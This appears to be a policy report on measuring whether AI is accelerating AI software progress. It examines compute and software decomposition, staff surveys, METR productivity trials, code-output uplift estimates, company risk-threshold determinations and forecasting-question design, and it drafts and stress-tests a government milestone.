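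The February essay tries to split up one such gain. Nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The author guesses, without having checked in detail, that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (6x), better learning algorithms (5x), fitting the software to the hardware (2.5x) and better data (8x). Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100x over seven years, or 1.9x a year.

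Direct comparisons of datasets show smaller effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large study that found most older web datasets were within 3x of one another in training efficiency, although the study's own new dataset reportedly gained 10x. Companies now also pay for expert-written material and practice tasks, whose contribution remains largely unmeasured.

Some gains can't be split between data and algorithms, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. For example, practice tasks with answers that a computer can check became far more valuable once developers learned to apply reinforcement learning to them. This is another reason to count both data and algorithms as software.

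Estimates of software progress also depend on how capability is measured. Better training data does little to improve a model's accuracy in predicting a fixed body of text but can greatly raise its benchmark scores. The 3x estimate from 2024 used text prediction and the 6x estimate from 2025 used benchmarks, so some of the difference may be data progress that the earlier estimate did not capture.

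### Catching up and moving ahead

Matching an old capability is easier than reaching a new one because followers know the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader did it, and can distill from stronger models.

A government that wants to know when many groups could train a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate. Setting a milestone for frontier progress requires knowing how far better software takes the strongest models beyond what the old methods would achieve with the same compute. Catch-up is visible in public data, but nobody can observe frontier progress directly, because companies don't train models with last year's methods at this year's largest scale. Scher's 16–60x figure describes catch-up, so it would be a poor baseline for a frontier milestone.

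Removing distilled models from the data changes the estimate only a little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found 6x a year without them and about 5x with them. Distillation could still matter, because developers often don't disclose it. Even a frontier model may be partly distilled, and the paper mentions that OpenAI's o3 may have been distilled from GPT-4.5.

### Post-training, longer thinking and the choice of test

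Training compute is a poor measure of the resources that reasoning models need. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first of these models improved scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as 10x more training compute would have. But reasoning models also use much more compute for every answer. If a developer lets an unchanged model think ten times longer and its score rises, an analyst who counts only training compute would record software progress, although the developer had only added compute when the model is used rather than in training.

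There is also little public data on post-training compute. If an analyst counts only pretraining compute, a company that doubles its spending on reinforcement learning appears to have improved its software. A milestone should count all training compute and fix how much compute a model may use per task.

Results also depend on the benchmark and the performance level. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes an image recognition study in which the time for required compute to halve differed by up to a factor of ten, depending on the accuracy chosen. An index of many benchmarks reduces this problem, but companies may train specifically for the tests they publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared tests that companies report with tests they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, which is less than three months of frontier progress, and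 the difference could have been chance. So training to the test probably doesn't explain much of the measured gain, at least for the models in that dataset.

### Which wordings survive

Suppose a company announces that its software now improves 10x a year. Whether this counts as a doubling depends on the baseline.

| Baseline software progress | Rate needed for twice the speed | Speed-up at 10x a year |
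|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 9x a year | 2.1x |
| 6x a year | 36x a year | 1.3x |
| 16x a year | 256x a year | 0.8x |

The company has passed the milestone if its progress is compared with the lowest baseline, but its software progress has slowed down if the highest is used. "Software progress doubles" is therefore too vague, and "software improves 9x a year" is no better unless the milestone also specifies how to measure the 9x.

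A comparison of two periods is much more reliable if the analyst uses the same method for both. Suppose the frontier used to gain 0.55 units a year and now gains 0.85, while compute keeps growing 4.5x a year. The table applies the lowest, average and highest slopes from the Llama families.

| Slope | Software progress before | Software progress after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22x a year | 265x a year | 1.8x |
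| 0.168 | 5.9x a year | 35x a year | 2.0x |
| 0.20 | 3.5x a year | 16x a year | 2.2x |

The estimated rates before the change differ by a factor of six, but the speed-ups are all close to 2x. Comparing the new 35x with the 3x in the 2024 paper would instead give an apparent speed-up of 3.2x. The milestone could require software progress to run twice as fast as in a named period, with the same benchmarks, compute accounting and slope used for both periods. A result within about 10% of the threshold would still be inconclusive, and the comparison is invalid if new methods have changed the slope.

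A drafter can avoid using the slope by fixing the amount of training compute. The milestone might require that the top index score among models trained with at most $10^{25}$ operations rise by twice as many points in a year as it did in the baseline year. It would also have to limit spending per task and exclude models trained on the outputs of stronger models. However, companies may put little effort into models of that size, and the milestone would miss improvements that need larger training runs.

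A company can get better evidence by training models of several sizes with both its baseline recipe and its current one. That would show how performance changes with scale under each recipe, and whether the gap between them widens. The largest of these runs should be as close to frontier size as the company can afford, since Epoch AI notes that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If the company won't run these tests or share the results, outsiders are better off with a milestone for overall progress, reported alongside the growth in training compute.

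## Judging how much of a speed-up AI itself caused

Separating software progress from added compute does not show whether people or AI systems produced the better software. At frontier companies, AI help has grown at the same time as staff, chips and budgets, so a faster pace could be due to any of them. Anthropic's current threshold and Google DeepMind's both require AI to have caused the acceleration, so applying them requires an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI.

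The measured speed-up is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\text{pace now}}{\text{baseline pace}} = \frac{\text{pace now}}{\text{pace now without AI help}} \times \frac{\text{pace now without AI help}}{\text{baseline pace}}$$

Analysts can estimate the left-hand side from capability scores. The right-hand side has AI's contribution first, then everything else that has changed since the baseline period, such as extra chips, new staff and a growing scarcity of good ideas.

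In a July 2026 note on coding agents, Thomas Kwa of METR imagines a company whose compute grows 8x over two years while AI help comes to be worth a 3.5x speed-up of its researchers. With Greenblatt's exponents, AI makes software progress 2x as fast and the extra chips make it about 2.5x as fast, or 5.1x together. (This leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.)

No single percentage describes how much of the speed-up AI caused. The company would lose 62% of its extra speed without AI and 76% without the new chips. These percentages add up to more than 100 because researchers with AI help also get more out of each chip. A milestone that requires AI to account for a substantial part of a doubling would be clearer if it set a minimum for AI's factor, such as 1.5x. It should also specify whether the imaginary company without AI keeps the chips that the real one bought with revenue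 from its AI products.

### Asking the staff

The quickest way to estimate AI's contribution is to ask employees, who know what their work is like with AI and may remember what it was like before. Anthropic did something similar for its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

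According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability the 16 staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have recorded unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely. METR considers this a significant flaw.

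Five people first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had since become more pessimistic about the model. One of them never answered the original question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in Anthropic's summaries of the exchanges and rated the follow-up a minor issue. But because Anthropic contacted only these five, the follow-up could hardly have raised the final estimate of risk. Anthropic would not have found out if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction.

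The survey's framing may have pushed answers the same way. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether a stricter safety level applied, then put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Even with better wording, the survey would not have tested for acceleration. METR points out that progress might speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the research direction. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. For the survey, it recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and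 either an option for probabilities below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The estimate covered the kinds of project they would have done anyway, so it should leave out most of the work that people do only because AI makes it quick. Anthropic finds the result plausible but expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

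Even if every answer was accurate, the company may not have been 4x as productive, because human review limits how much of the extra code it can use. Anthropic reports that its employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses 1.55x for the same model but offers no measurement to support it. He suspects that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he is right, people disagree partly because they mean different things by productivity. He would therefore rather survey employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in forecasting than survey a representative sample. He also suggests that an outside group run the surveys at several companies, and that Anthropic publish the estimates of key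 individuals.

A few careful respondents are probably more useful than many hasty ones for a question this hard. But employees who follow AI forecasting may share the assumptions of the forecasters who will use their answers, so a survey should report their estimates next to those of other staff.

### Timing the work

A randomised trial measures time instead of relying on people's impressions. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Kwa notes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

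The developers had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. The same error in the Anthropic poll would lower its 4x estimate to 2.8x, still far above Greenblatt's 1.55x. But there is little reason to expect exactly the same error, because Kwa attributes the developers' misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in total. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than the estimates suggest, but it considers the data unreliable for measuring how much.

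The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate the speed-up from AI if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and the other two take 1 hour each, so the whole set takes 74 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.35x. If the developer withholds the two 1-hour tasks, the trial measures a speed-up of only 1.11x. As AI improves, developers have more reason to withhold such tasks, and the trial misses more of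 the speed-up.

The tasks that developers did submit also had problems. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers' work differed in quality depending on whether they could use AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also randomise by developer, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

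Chan and colleagues propose comparing how people alone, AI alone and the two together perform on AI research. They warn that results from different years would be hard to compare, because human participants vary in skill and their performance is less reproducible than AI's. A company could reduce this problem by keeping the tasks fixed and testing people with and without AI each time. It would then have a credible estimate of the speed-up on those tasks, but would still have to judge how well the tasks represent its research.

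### Counting the code

Companies can measure output without asking anyone to stop using AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. It describes that period as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, while Kwa takes it to be 2021–2024. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose in 2025, so baselines of 2024 and 2021–2024 should give the same result. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so 8x would mean a larger increase.

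Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa tries to work out what gain it does imply. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, writing and meetings, and assumes conservatively that AI speeds up only the coding. If researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on coding before AI, and now produce $M$ times as much code, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an overall uplift of

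$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half their time on coding, this is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Kwa then checks whether the answer depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, using the more general CES formula:

| Code and other work are | Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up implied by 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
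| In between (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Substitutes | 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can substitute for other work. If code is useful only alongside other work, researchers who code faster will spend less time coding. They must then code extremely fast to produce 8x as much, and they also have more time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they spend more time coding and need a smaller speed-up to reach 8x. These effects nearly cancel partly by luck, because the formula is least sensitive to substitution when code output has grown about 7.4x.

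Kwa also estimates that the uplift would fall to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. He concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. If AI also made their other work 1.3x as fast, the 2.83x estimate would rise to 3.2x.

The argument is weaker on code quality. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2x and 2.6x as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83x gives 4.4x. Some of the remaining extra code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. Researchers may also write more code because directing an agent is fun.

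His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of more than 2x plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5x as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5x. The table applies Kwa's simple formula with each of these adjustments and varies the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets this share at half throughout, though he is quite unsure of it.

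| Growth in useful code | One third of time on coding | Half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x, counting every line equally | 2.0x | 2.8x | 4.0x |
| 4.4x, with Kwa's allowance for wordiness | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| 2.5x, with Rush's allowance for wordy and low-value code | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.8x |

The same count of merged code therefore fits both Greenblatt's 1.55x and the staff's 4x. Kwa's best reply is that code per person rose from 2.5x the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 8x two quarters later. The newer models did not seem much wordier, so wordiness probably explains little of that rise. It could still explain much of the first 2.5x, and people who no longer have time to read all their code may let it grow longer.

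Anthropic could narrow the range with data it presumably has. Records of how staff divided their time before AI would help estimate $\beta$, and reviewers could compare samples of old and new code to judge how many lines now do the work of one old line.

The value of AI's work is harder to assess. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists it among the work it would not have done without AI, so counting the fixes as four years of added research labour would overstate their value.

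### Tracking what AI does

Automation measures track which parts of research AI can do or is already doing. They are good evidence that AI could be a cause of a speed-up, but they don't measure the size of its effect.

One example is the result that Mythos Preview beat researchers' decisions 64% of the time. Anthropic asked the model what it would do next at 129 moments from real work sessions, chosen because the researcher then took a detour. The human choices therefore had known room for improvement. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% for Opus 4.5 to 64% for Mythos Preview is informative because both models faced the same moments, but neither number means that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

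Tests of speed similarly depend on the starting point. Anthropic asks each model to make the training code for a small AI system run faster, a task on which a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged 69x on the usual code, but 14x when it started from code that was already optimised. A frontier company's training code has presumably been heavily optimised too, so the smaller number is the better guide, though it covers only one step of the research.

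Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If the company had counted this as a finished research project, it would have recorded a large gain from AI that had little effect on its next model.

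Chan and colleagues propose 14 automation metrics, including headcount, the share of compute that goes to running AI internally, and a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval. Almost all of the metrics can change for reasons other than automation. Headcount may fall because funding has run out. It may stay high while automation advances, because people become more valuable as long as some essential tasks still need them. A survey of time savings can miss a task that AI has taken over completely, since researchers may no longer think of it as part of their job.

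Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together, which is also when they help most with attribution. Suppose the pace of software progress doubles while headcount and experiment compute grow at their old rates, and researchers now spend most of the day directing and checking AI. AI would be the most likely cause. If hiring and chip purchases had also doubled, the same change in working habits would be much weaker evidence that AI was responsible. A company could also compare teams that adopted agents early with those that adopted them late, as long as the early teams weren't already faster.

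### Anthropic's findings in July and September

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the research abilities of its Mythos 5 model were on the expected trend. The July system card for Opus 5 addresses causes more directly and reports that Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic gave the most weight to its finding that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones.

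Anthropic based the first judgement on its capability index and on internal measures that combine estimates of productivity with data on usage and output. It publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons. The second judgement comes from using the model every day. Anthropic describes AI's help as substantial on well-defined tasks and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. It did not use its automated research tests in the decision, because Opus 5 had passed the human-level mark on all but two of them.

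Anthropic also points out that its internal measures did not jump when Opus 5 arrived, and that staff did not adopt the model as quickly as they would have adopted a big advance. This is good evidence that Opus 5 is about as useful as the model before it, but poor evidence about AI's total contribution, which could have grown from 1.2x to 1.9x over several releases without a jump at any of them.

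A similar gap appears in the April card for Mythos Preview, where Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the steeper trend, earlier models would be responsible, not the one under assessment. Greenblatt replies in the Redwood Research post that this has the reasoning backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

Outsiders can make a rough check with published estimates. The table uses Greenblatt's constants to convert three of them into overall progress, then divides METR's later estimate of a 1.9x speed-up by each result.

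| Estimate of researcher uplift | AI's contribution to overall progress | What other causes must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt) | 1.2x | 1.6x |
| 2.5x (Kwa) | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 1.75x | 1.1x |

AI's contribution stays below 2x in every row, which supports Anthropic's finding. But with the highest labour exponent that Greenblatt considers plausible, the staff's 4x would be just enough for a doubling. The last column is only approximate, because the 1.9x is relative to a period when AI already gave some help. Even so, the same measured speed-up could be due almost entirely to AI or mostly to other things, depending on which estimate of uplift is right.

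In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 and added that external testing was "consistent with this determination". METR (2026) examined whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. For its capability tests, METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest in AI research. Such tests provide evidence mainly about what the model could do from now on, and much less about how Anthropic had been working in the preceding months.

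METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. So METR's testing gives some support to Anthropic's view of the model, but it doesn't independently show that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

In November, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold after all, but this left open how much its existing models had contributed. Outsiders can test the public models and compare their scores, but they can't check the internal productivity estimates or how Anthropic converts them into a pace of progress. In its review of the February risk report, METR had suggested that Anthropic report its algorithmic efficiency over time and its spending on research inputs. With those figures, an outside analyst could estimate how fast the company would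 progress with its people and chips alone.

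## A milestone drafted in full and tested on hard cases

The milestone below is an illustration written for this report, and no company or forecaster uses it. It is for a government that wants to know whether AI capabilities are arriving twice as fast as before, so that it can prepare sooner.

| Clause | Draft wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Growth in the capability of the world's best publicly released model, from all causes | The government has to be ready whatever caused the speed-up |
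| Scale | Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Equal multiples of effective compute add roughly equal numbers of points, so twice the points means twice the speed |
| Baseline | The slope from April 2024 to December 2025, about 15 points a year | Fixed dates stop the target from moving, and these leave out the slower years before reasoning models |
| Threshold | A best estimate of at least 30 points a year | Errors in either direction then count equally |
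| Window | A straight line through the record-setting models of the past 12 months | Over a few months, one release could decide the result |
| Attribution | Not needed for the verdict, but the panel estimates how fast progress would be if research staff worked without AI | The cause affects the response but is too uncertain to decide the verdict |
| Data source | Epoch AI's published scores, with both slopes from the same edition | Revisions to the index could otherwise look like progress |
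| Who resolves it | Five people with no financial interest in an AI company | Someone has to rule on doubtful cases, such as a model that trained on the test questions |
| If the source fails | The panel picks the most similar index | The government still needs an answer |

The tests assume that compute accounts for 40% of baseline progress and software for 60%.

### Compute without AI, and AI without compute

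In the first case, training compute starts to grow twice as fast and AI contributes nothing to research. Overall progress speeds up by a factor of $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$, so the index rises 21 points a year and the milestone is correctly not met. Compute alone would meet it only by growing 3.5 times as fast as before. If training compute normally grows 4.2x a year, the estimate for 2018–2024 in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, that means growth of about 150x a year. The government would want to know about growth that fast even if AI played no part in it.

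In the second case, AI doubles the speed of software progress just as training compute stops growing. Overall progress is then $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ times the previous pace, or 18 points a year instead of 15. A slope estimated from five models in one year has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so an analyst could easily miss the difference. But without AI the pace would have fallen to 9 points a year, so AI has doubled it.

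The "not met" verdict is correct about how fast capabilities are arriving, but the government would miss an important change. If compute growth returned to its old rate, progress would immediately run 1.6x as fast as in the baseline period. To fix this, the panel publishes a second verdict next to the first. It divides the current pace by the pace it would expect without AI help, and calls progress "AI-driven" if this ratio is at least 1.5x. The ratio is 1x in the first case and 2x in the second.

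### One model jumps ahead

The draft's window clause follows a method that forecasters already use. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, fits a line through the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months. This method can give badly wrong results after a jump like Mythos Preview's. Suppose developers release a leading model every three months, and the third is 7.5 points above the trend while the next two are back on the old line.

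| Month of release | Points above the first model | Sets a record? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.75 | Yes |
| 6 | 15 | Yes |
| 9 | 11.25 | No |
| 12 | 15 | No, it ties |

Only the first three models set records, and the line through them rises 15 points in six months. The panel would have to announce that the rate of progress had doubled to 30 points a year, although the best score has risen by 15 points over the whole year.

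Comparing the best score at the end of the 12 months with the best score at the start is better than using the fitted line. The repaired clause requires a gain of at least 30 points, with at least 10 in each half of the year. In the example the gain is 15, or 1x the trend. If the later models had kept the 7.5-point lead, it would have been 22.5, or 1.5x. A single jump of 15 points above the trend could bring the total to 30, but the milestone would not be met because the other half of the year would add only 7.5. The comparison is simpler than the fitted line and only slightly less precise. If each score is off by about 2 points, the standard error is about 2.8 points for the gain and 2.5 for the slope.

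### AI outside the research team

In the fourth case, AI produces much better training data, which doubles the speed of software progress, and helps design chips that let training compute grow 1.5x as fast. It doesn't make the research staff any faster. Overall progress speeds up by a factor of $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.8$. AI has caused the whole increase, but the draft measures AI's contribution only by how progress would run if the staff worked without AI. Taking away their AI assistants would change nothing, so the panel would record an AI factor of 1x.

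The repaired clause covers every use of AI, including data generation, grading and chip design. The imaginary companies should still keep every AI system that was public by 31 December 2025 and use it however they like, because real companies were already training models on AI-made data during the baseline period. The AI factor then measures what newer systems add. In this case it is 1.8x, so progress is AI-driven but has not quite doubled.

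This cut-off also makes the factor easier to test. METR's second trial had problems because developers refused to work without AI. They might agree to work with an older model instead, and companies can keep old models running for these tests.

### The strongest model stays secret

Suppose nobody has a hidden model ahead of the public ones at the start of a year. Over the year, the best public score rises 16 points, and one company finishes a model that scores another 14 points higher but keeps it for internal use. The frontier has advanced 30 points, but under the draft the panel counts only 16 and reports hardly any speed-up. A government would want the hidden model to count, since the company can use it for research and thieves might steal it.

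Question writers have dealt with secret models in different ways. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* counts models whether or not OpenAI releases them. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* avoids questions that nobody can resolve accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret system.

A government has more options than a question writer because it can ask for the data. The repaired clause requires companies to give the panel, in confidence, the score and date of first internal use of every model that sets a record. Chan and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for commercially sensitive metrics, which companies could share only with auditors or key government officials. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has gone further and called for AI companies to be required to publicly disclose their progress towards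 recursive self-improvement. Without a legal duty to report, the panel would depend on companies volunteering their best results.

Adding internal models would exaggerate the speed-up if the baseline contains only public ones. If companies normally use a model for three months before release, switching to internal dates moves the frontier forward by 3.75 points. The year's gain would then be 18.75 points, an apparent speed-up of 1.25x even though the pace had not changed. Companies must therefore supply internal dates for the baseline period as well.

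The panel also needs a rule for models it learns about late. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* debated whether a new model could qualify after the event, on problems it had not seen, because the underlying prediction was that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. What matters to a government is whether the capability exists, so the panel should count a model from its first internal use and reopen a verdict for up to a year if a hidden model comes to light.

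### The benchmarks saturate

In the last case, the pace of progress really has doubled, but the best models now score 97–99% on nearly every benchmark in the index. The index can no longer separate them well and rises only 12 points. Under the draft, the panel would report that progress had slowed to 0.8x. The fallback clause wouldn't help, because Epoch AI is still publishing scores.

The repaired milestone has a third verdict, "not measurable". The panel must give this verdict unless the index contains at least five benchmarks on which the best model scores between 10% and 90%. After giving it, the panel looks for a replacement index that has scored at least five models from the baseline period, so that old and new models are on one scale. If no such index exists, each member estimates the speed-up, with a range, from the available evidence. The panel uses the median estimate as its result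 and must publish it within 90 days.

They might have other kinds of good evidence. In the discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one contributor thought it plausible that METR could tell next year whether AI gives a 10x uplift, but not whether a time horizon exceeds 200 hours. New benchmarks will probably be slower and more expensive to use. Epoch AI's page *The future of AI* summarises a May 2026 article, which says that replacements for the classic reasoning tests have to give up at least one of four properties: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who still outperform the AI. If the replacement takes months to run, the panel will have to rely on its own estimate in the meantime.

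### The milestone rewritten for other purposes

A forecasting question needs an answer that strangers will accept on a known date. A company's safety trigger has to fire while there is still time to act, even if it sometimes gives false alarms. The table shows how the repaired milestone changes for each use.

| Clause | Government milestone, repaired | Forecasting question | Company trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
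| Quantity | World's best model, including unreleased ones | World's best public model | Company's own best model, including unreleased ones |
| Scale | Index points | Index points | Index points on an in-house version |
| Baseline | April 2024 to December 2025 | Same | Same period, company's own models |
| Threshold | 30 points, with at least 10 in each half | Any gain, sorted into ranges | 11 points, or either of two warning signs |
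| Window | 12 months | Calendar year 2027 | Six months |
| Attribution | Separate verdict at an AI factor of 1.5x | None | Fires if the company can't rule out an AI factor of 1.5x |
| Data source | Public scores and confidential reports | Public scores only | All internal data |
| Who resolves it | Panel of five | One named judge who does not bet | The company or an outside reviewer, either of which can fire it |
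| If the source fails | New index, then the panel's estimate | Named substitute, then the median of three named people | The trigger fires |

### What goes wrong with real questions

Many existing questions use one published number. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the highest score that Epoch AI reports by the end of the year. If Epoch AI changes what the scores mean, Lifland, the named judge, can convert them or declare the question ambiguous. This works well for a level, but a pace depends on two scores, and a revision to either changes it.

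When a new version of METR's time horizons raised the values for late 2025, a trader on Manifold's doubling-time question noticed that the higher starting point would make growth in 2026 look slower. Another trader worked out what would happen if METR published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The question would still resolve, with a doubling time of 3.7 months, using seven models from the preceding 12 months, so the answer for 2026 would be based mostly on data from 2025.

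METR's numbers also depend on how it models the test results. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) discusses a mistake METR had recently fixed and many reasonable alternatives to its method. Most of the alternatives would lower the recent horizons at 50% success, and they would often raise those at 80%. Updating the analysis could therefore change the answer even if the test results stayed the same.

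Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gives METR two months after the deadline to evaluate models released late in the period. It also states the pace that each range of answers implies. A best horizon of 8 hours would mean a doubling every 7 months since GPT-5, and 24 hours would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. But its top two ranges begin at 16 and 24 hours, where METR's tasks no longer give reliable results. If METR stops publishing a comparable headline figure, the question may resolve as "N/A", which cancels the bets.

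One trader quoted an informal poll in which METR staff gave, on average, about a 60% chance that a similar question for the end of 2026 would not end up ambiguous. Another trader replied that a 40% chance of ambiguity "seems pretty bad".

Cancelling bets can also distort the forecast, because tests are most likely to run out when progress is fastest. Suppose the true chance of a doubling is 20%. The question has a 70% chance of cancellation if progress doubles and a 32.5% chance if it doesn't, which makes 40% overall. Among the outcomes that do resolve, a doubling has a probability of only

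$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.675} = 10\%$$

A trader who cares only about winning would bet on 10%, and a reader would take the price as a forecast that a doubling is half as likely as it really is.

Some questions instead rely on a company's own report. *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025) opened on the forecasting platform Metaculus in July 2025. Its 45 forecasters expected OpenAI to report the High level in December 2028 and the Critical level, which includes the fivefold speed-up, in September 2031. These dates combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of what OpenAI will announce. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, a copy of the Metaculus question, also has ambiguous answers such as "Before H1 2027", which literally means before January 2027 but could be misread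 by a hurried trader as before July.

The company can also change its definitions. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, the High level for this kind of risk required AI that could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase. Since 2025, the level has required help equivalent to a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that another rewrite was under way in August. The Manifold question that counts unreleased models avoids this problem by using the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023. But OpenAI has no reason to keep reporting against a definition it has replaced, so a question that uses an old definition needs someone else to judge whether the level has been reached.

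A Manifold question on automated AI research can resolve "yes" only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind makes the claim in an official publication. If none of them does so by the end of 2027, the question resolves "no", even if one has automated its research without announcing it.

Forecasters' opinions are easier to observe. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* counts it as a surprise if the odds Metaculus gives to machines matching human experts triple within two months. A rise in probability from 25% to 50% would be enough. Anyone can check this, but it measures how wrong forecasters think they were. If everyone expected the pace of progress to double and it did, the odds might hardly move.

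The public version of the milestone could read, "By how many points will the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027?" The possible answers are under 15 (a speed-up of under 1x), 15 to under 22.5 (1–1.5x), 22.5 to under 30 (1.5–2x), and 30 or more (at least 2x). The judge takes both scores from the last edition of the index that Epoch AI publishes by the end of February 2028, which leaves two months to test models released late in 2027.

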